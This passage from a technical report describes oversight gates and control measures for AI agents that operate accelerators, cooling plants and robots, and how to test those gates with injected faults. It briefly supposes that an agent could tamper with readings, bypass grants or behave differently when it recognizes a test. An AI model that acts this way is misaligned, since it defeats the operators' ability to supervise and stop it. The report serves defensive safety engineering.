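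These plateaus resemble a rollout more than a gate on one action, since the evidence comes from several fills over one or more days. The pilot-beam rule is closer to phased authorization because it tests the ring minutes or less before the strong beam arrives. CERN uses both, and no AI agent controls either. *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that an upgrade of the LHC is under way and should finish around 2030. The thresholds may change as a result.

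### AI agents at accelerators

Language-model agents have begun to operate smaller parts of accelerators. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, which produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. A mistake that causes any loss of the beam normally stops work for at least half an hour.

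In the main demonstration, a user asked the agent to test how certain magnets affect the beam's size. The agent looked up the range of gaps each magnet had used over the previous three days. It then wrote and ran a program that moved each magnet from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, with 30 points in each direction. At each point the program waited five seconds and measured the beam five times. The preparation took minutes instead of several hours, and the measurements took about an hour.

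The agent can read widely, but an operator has to approve any write to the control system. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the underlying software, which shows the operator the complete plan before anything runs and can restrict the agent to listed channels and safe ranges. Operators can change the approval settings during a session with a short typed command. This is convenient, but under phased authorization the agent must have no way to issue that command.

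An operator who approves the magnet program approves around 60 movements of each magnet at once. The program measures the beam after every movement, but Hellert and colleagues describe no rule that stops it if the beam size differs from a prediction. Such a rule would be easy to add. The agent could state the expected beam size for each gap in advance, and the gate could leave the magnet where it is after a mismatch.

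At Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source, an agent controls scans with an X-ray microscope. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in the sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated its centre, and issued a single scan command with those coordinates, so it didn't have to move motors or open shutters one by one.

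Du and colleagues advise laboratories to treat an agent as a "fallible operator", never as a safety controller. They recommend a gateway between the agent and the equipment that is read-only by default and permits writes only to the channels a task needs. Changing the agent's code can't remove this restriction. A person should confirm any consequential or irreversible action, and a shared lock should prevent two programs from commanding the same instrument. They also require a new measurement after repairs to computers and networks.

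Other laboratories divide the responsibility in similar ways. In *Lightfall* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can run scans at a beamline, but the motor controllers and radiation safety systems reject unsafe commands whether they come from the agent or a person. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to use language models for finding information, writing code and routine analysis, and to treat their output as suggestions that need human oversight.

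A related machine, which makes X-ray mirrors by depositing thin layers of material, has the best protected measurements. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent writes and runs the recipes but can neither change nor choose the measurements used to judge the mirrors. A person must separately permit sensitive operations. Nobody has tested these protections against a deliberate attack, and several limits, including those on thickness and running time, are written rules that the operator applies. The measurements are also used to judge the deposited structure, whereas a gate would need results from between layers or from a small test piece.

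Such agents are still rare. In September 2025, Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues collected 29 responses about accelerators worldwide for *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026). About a third of the machines had no real automation, and none was fully automatic. When asked what would drive the next step, 62% of respondents named automatic tuning algorithms, while language models remained marginal.

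The need for human approval may decrease. Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* announces a project to test its agent framework at several accelerators. Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Science with Digital Twins* describes a planned agent that would keep the Advanced Light Source's injector tuned "without operator intervention". If nobody approves each change, a gate that checks the beam after a small adjustment becomes more important.

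### Cooling plants

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. By 2018 a newer version was applying the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. From the rest, it chose the most efficient action that met the operators' safety limits. A local control system checked the choice against its own limits before applying it. Operators could return to conventional control at any time.

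Google began with narrow limits, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao wrote that Google would widen the limits "as the technology matures". This was to happen after months of experience, and confirming the effect of one action did not authorize a larger one. Over nine months the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. They don't say that the limits had already changed.

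Every five minutes, the system used new readings to choose its next action, as in ordinary feedback control. This cycle wasn't a gate either, since Gamble and Gao don't describe a rule that blocked the next action until the last one had produced its predicted effect. The system already predicted temperatures, so a separate gate could have recorded each prediction and compared it with the result.

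Joo and Kim's dry-air plant, described earlier, shows what such control looked like in 2026. Its software limits the range of each setpoint, the size of each step, and the total change per hour and overall. It also requires a wait between changes and checks whether a person has recently adjusted the plant. These limits are much closer to an envelope than Google's general boundaries are, but the software allows the next change once the wait ends, whether or not the last one had any effect.

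In a slow plant, this allows changes to pile up. Suppose an agent lowers a setpoint by 1 °C every hour in a room with a time constant of three hours. Three hours after the first change, the agent has made three changes, but less than half of their combined effect has appeared, so it may wrongly make a fourth. The limit on total change would eventually stop it. A gate would block the second change until the room had cooled by the amount predicted for the first.

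The gate would also need a sensor that is reliable under the plant's operating conditions. Joo and Kim's plant mostly runs below about 5% relative humidity, where its humidity sensors are unreliable, so its operating rules give priority to dew-point sensors. A gate that used the humidity sensors could hold a correct change or release a wrong one, however long it waited.

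## Testing the gate before relying on it

Months of smooth operation are weak evidence that a gate works, because most actions would have gone right without it. Engineers therefore have to cause faults deliberately and measure what happens. They need several measures, because a gate that refuses everything would never make a false release but would be useless.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
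|---|---|---|
| False-release rate | Wrong or unknown effects after which the gate released the next phase, as a share of all wrong or unknown effects | 2 releases in 400 tests with a faulty valve, or 0.5% |
| False-hold rate | Correct phases that the gate stopped, as a share of all correct phases | 12 holds in 1,000 correct phases, or 1.2% |
| Effect before detection | The largest departure from the plan before the hold takes effect | The tank reaches 2.4 °C above plan |
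| Time to a safe hold | From the start of the fault until the equipment is in its hold | The valve is shut 1.8 seconds after the network fails |
| Time lost per completed task | All extra waiting, including false holds, divided by the number of completed tasks | 12 seconds per pick |

In the last example, a robot arm's routine checks add six seconds to each pick. If 1% of picks also end in a false hold that takes ten minutes to clear, the average delay doubles to 12 seconds per pick.

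Or proposes four similar measures for any runtime check on a robot. The *unsafe-action intervention rate* is the share of invalid actions that the check modified, blocked or escalated. For a gate, this is 100% minus the false-release rate. The *false block rate* corresponds to the false-hold rate. The *pre-commit intervention rate* counts only interventions made while the action could still be stopped. If the first rate is 98% and the pre-commit rate is 90%, the check intervened too late on 8% of invalid actions.

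The *residual violation score* is the average amount by which actions still exceed their limits after the check. An assessor should also ask for the maximum, because an average can hide a serious failure. A single 5 °C overshoot in 1,000 tests adds only 0.005 °C to the average. The assessor should also count a switch to a backup controller as an intervention, which Or's formulas don't do, although it is one of the possible decisions. When there were no cases to measure, Or advises reporting a rate as "not applicable". A gate that was never tested on a wrong effect has no false-release rate, so writing 0% would be misleading.

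Average times can also mislead. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitoring AI-controlled robots, defines mean detection time using only the failures that the monitor detects. A monitor that caught only one failure in ten would score very well on this measure if it caught that one within a second. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a forum post about a limiter placed between a controller and a motor, suggests reporting the median delay along with the 95th and 99th percentiles. If 99 stops take 0.1 seconds each and one takes 2 seconds, the average is only about 0.12 seconds. During the 2-second stop, the warehouse robot, moving at 0.4 m/s, would travel 0.8 metres and use up all its reliable clearance, unless its distance limit stopped it first.

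### The cost of a tighter gate

For the tank's first move, the gate averages five readings, and the predicted rise is 1.5 °C. Suppose the designers treat a response 50% too strong as a fault. The table shows how often the gate would make each error at different tolerances.

| Accepted average | Readings | False holds when the response is correct | False releases when it is 50% too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
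| 0.75 to 2.25 °C | 5 | 0.08% | 50% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 °C | 5 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 1.2 to 1.8 °C | 5 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 °C | 20 | Under 0.001% | 1.3% |

Narrowing the tolerance while still taking five readings reduces one error but increases the other. Taking 20 readings reduces both, and adds two and a half minutes if the readings are 10 seconds apart.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied when stopping a robot is worth the interruption. They simulated 1,562 attempts at manipulation tasks by robots under the control of vision-language-action models. They saved the complete state of each attempt at regular points, then restarted from those points 128,340 times to compare carrying on with a scripted recovery. They also calculated the cost of stopping and starting again. In simplified form, their highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

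$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C}$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor detects, *S* the average saving from stopping a detected failure early, and *C* the cost of a false alarm.

Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would beat never intervening only if it raised false alarms in fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. For each completed task, using it cost more than never intervening by about 8% of the cost of a reset. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor beat never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons.

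Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so missing one caused no damage or injury. Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose one heating in 100 goes wrong, the gate detects 90% of these failures, and a false hold wastes half an hour. If each detection saves ten hours of work on a batch, the gate is worthwhile with a false-hold rate of up to 18%. If each detection saves only half an hour, the limit is 0.9%. When a false release could injure someone, the designers should set the permitted rate of false releases first, then reduce false holds with better measurements.

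An alarm is also useless if nothing can be done in response. In one group of 66 failed attempts, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cautiously estimated that only 14 had a point from which continuing had at least a 50% chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the recovery routine was also available, but in other conditions the same routine made success less likely. Tests of a gate must therefore cover its hold and exit as well as its detection of faults.

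Tests of two other runtime checks don't show how well a gate confirms a physical effect, though both methods can stop a bad action early. RoboGuard, which Or cites, is a set of safeguards for robots that use language models. In its own tests, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera-based failure detector with a forecast of what the proposed action will do, and tests the method in simulation and on real robots.

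### Why operators bypass a gate

If one phase in 1,000 is faulty and the gate wrongly stops 1% of the correct ones, about 10 of every 11 holds are false. Operators who have cleared ten false holds will expect the next one to be false too, and may approve it without looking, widen the tolerance or disconnect the sensor.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises operators to compare the numbers of false alarms and real faults. The forum post raises the question of whether nuisance stops would encourage people to bypass a limiter, but has no data. NVIDIA's muting of the forklift's onboard safety system is a response to the same pressure.

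The operators need a quick, legitimate way to clear a false hold, such as taking a separate measurement that the gate can check, because a rule against bypassing the gate won't remove the pressure to do so. The plant should record every override and investigate repeated false holds as faults in the gate. A rise in overrides is an early sign that the tolerance is too tight or a sensor is deteriorating.

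### From simulation to supervised operation

CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly. More realistic tests with real hardware come next, and the system enters production only after enough testing elsewhere. For the tank, this could mean four stages:

1. The engineers run the gate's software against a simulated tank. They can repeat thousands of faults, including ones that would destroy a real tank.
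2. They connect the real gate and valve controller to the simulated tank. This reveals slow messages, wrong units and clocks that disagree.
3. They fill the real tank with water and reduce the steam supply until even a fully open valve can't cause damage. They can now test the thermometers, cables, valve and hold together.
4. They heat real batches under supervision, with an operator beside a manual shut-off valve. The first batches should be ones the plant can afford to lose.

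A design that fails at any stage returns to the earliest stage that could reproduce the failure. Testing at reduced energy limits the harm from mistakes, but it misses faults that depend on full pressure, heat or speed, as Ingenuity's slow rotor test did. During the third stage, engineers should raise the energy in steps and repeat the important fault tests at each step.

### Faults to inject

The table gives a minimum set for the tank.

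| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Repeat the neighbouring tank's last temperature | The gate holds. "No warming" meets the specification, but a working thermometer would also show some noise. |
| Biased reading | Make one thermometer read 10 °C too low | The gate holds because a second thermometer disagrees, even though the measured rise is correct. |
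| Late reading | Deliver the result 16 minutes after the steam starts | The gate rejects it, because the limit is 15 minutes. |
| Missing reading | Unplug the thermometer during the observation | The gate records an indeterminate result and does not repeat the burst. |
| Wrong actuator response | Open the valve three times as far as commanded, then jam it open | The gate holds and a separate shut-off valve stops the steam. |
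| Expired grant | Deliver a five-second grant after six seconds | The valve stays shut. |
| Lost communication | Disconnect the gate while the valve is open | The valve controller closes the valve by its own clock. |

Engineers should inject each fault as close to its physical source as possible. Typing a false temperature into the gate's software bypasses the sensor, the cable and the unit conversion. A test that sent numbers to CERN's interlock in the expected units would have missed the unit error behind the 2021 false release.

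The moment at which a fault is injected also matters, because a lost connection is harmless before the valve opens but may be dangerous while it is open, and a thermometer can fail just after the gate has confirmed a phase. Injecting ten kinds of fault at six moments in each of three phases already requires 180 tests. Someone other than the gate's designers should choose some of the combinations of fault and moment, because designers tend to test the faults they have already thought of. The tests must also include correct actions under ordinary disturbances, such as sunlight on the tank, to measure false holds.

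An AI agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so some faults should occur unannounced during supervised work.

### Faults that appear after the first move

Most of the faults in the table can show up at the first check. If the tests contained only such faults, a gate that checked once and then permitted the rest of the action could get a perfect score.

The tank with the strengthening reaction is a good additional test, because its first temperature rise looks normal and the overheating comes later. A gate passes only if it shortens the later phases or holds before the temperature reaches 3 °C above plan. The engineers should repeat the test with the reaction starting to strengthen at different points, including just after the last planned check.

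Other machines need their own versions of the test. A test box can have a base that gives way halfway through a lift, and a rover can drive from firm ground onto a thin crust over sand. For a drone, a simulator can add strong wind above the height of the first hover. In some of these cases, the gate will detect the fault only after the damage. That means the phases are too long or the action is unsuitable, and adjusting the tolerance won't help.

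### What trials without a false release prove

Suppose a gate faces *n* independent faults and makes no false release. If its true false-release rate is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no false releases, the limit *r* is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false release. If one of the 300 trials ends in a false release, *r* rises to about 1.6%, and the engineers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

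The trials must be independent. Running the same stuck valve 300 times in a simulator that always gives the same answer counts as one trial, so the engineers have to vary the starting temperature, fill level, noise and timing the way these would vary in use.

The 1% limit also applies only to the mixture of faults in the tests. If the 300 trials cover ten kinds of fault with 30 trials each, the limit for any one kind is about 10%. A plant where most real faults are of one kind might have a false-release rate far above 1%. The trials provide no evidence about kinds of fault they didn't include.

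Engineers can estimate the practical risk by multiplying the limit on the gate's false-release rate by how often faults occur. If one phase in 200 has a fault and the gate wrongly releases at most 1% of those, there is at most one false release in 20,000 phases on average. A plant that runs 340 phases a day could still have one about every two months, so the envelope of each phase must keep the consequences of a false release tolerable.

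Supervised operation adds little to this estimate. At the same fault rate, 1,000 supervised phases contain only about five real faults. If the gate stops all five, its actual false-release rate could still be as high as 45%. Those phases are much more useful for measuring false holds.

Testing alone also can't demonstrate the reliability required of many safety functions. Showing that a gate has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the robot-safety figure given earlier, would take nearly 7 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 770 years on one machine. Engineers also need failure data for the components and an analysis of how those components can fail together.

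Changes to the equipment can make old test results irrelevant. After installing a new sensor, cable or software version, the plant should retest every fault that involves it. A new AI model doesn't change the gate, but it may make different mistakes, so the plant should check whether the tested mixture of faults still represents them.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, several laws and standards cover parts of a gate, but none of the provisions described here requires anyone to confirm the effect of a small action before permitting a larger one.

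According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date also given in a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not cause actions beyond a defined task and movement space, which amounts to an outer envelope. Manufacturers must also enable software-based safety systems to record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

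Several general requirements would affect a gate's design. A loss of power or communication must not create a hazard, and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings where this could be dangerous. The provision closest to phased authorization requires machines that must start or stop in a particular sequence for safety to have devices that enforce the correct order, but it doesn't require measuring each step's effect.

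An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The amending text on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to add those requirements through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a machinery product, so they could affect a gate that relies on a learned detector to protect people.

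IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and NVIDIA describes it as the leading one for robotics. In 2026, Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was having its safety software inspected against it. The standard covers how reliably a safety function works, while a risk assessment determines which functions the equipment needs. The standard therefore doesn't require a gate, though a company could build one to meet it.

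ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety, is still in development. Its first part will set requirements for using AI in safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing. The second use fits a gate well. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, engineers can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods for both uses.

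CISA's voluntary guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. Where AI actively changes control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, "alternative sensor output" or points at which a person can intervene. A gate could serve all three purposes, but the guidance doesn't recommend withholding the next step until a sensor confirms the previous one.

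### A checklist for the assessor

An assessor should see the evidence for each answer. A missing answer is a reason to withhold approval, just as a missing reading is a reason for the gate to hold.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the equipment stay safe if the gate refuses the next phase? | A test in which the hold outlasts the observation and the decision |
| Is the first move tolerable if the agent is completely wrong? | A worst-case calculation that adds up the first moves of all agents |
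| What enforces the envelope? | Hardware, or a limiter whose settings the agent can't change |
| Can the sensors measure the first effect? | Noise measurements and the required number of readings |
| Could the response strengthen later? | Tests or physical reasoning that limit the strongest credible response |
| Who set the prediction and tolerance, and when? | A record from before the action, with a tolerance set by the people responsible for the equipment |
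| Do the sensors measure the effect or only the command? | A diagram of every step from the command to the hazard |
| Can the agent change, select or influence a reading? | A list of its permissions and the results of attempts to tamper |
| What do the sensors have in common? | A list of shared power supplies, cables, software and suppliers |
| Can the agent reach the actuator without a grant? | Attempted commands through every other connection |
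| What happens when a reading, grant or connection fails? | Fault tests in every state of the gate |
| Do the tests include faults that appear after the first move? | The largest departure from the plan in each test |
| How strong is the evidence on false releases? | The number of independent trials and the upper limit for each kind of fault |
| Do operators trust the gate? | Records of false holds, overrides and the time lost |
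| Does the safety function work without the gate? | An emergency trip with the gate switched off |
| Which changes cancel the approval? | A list covering sensors, software, equipment and the AI model |
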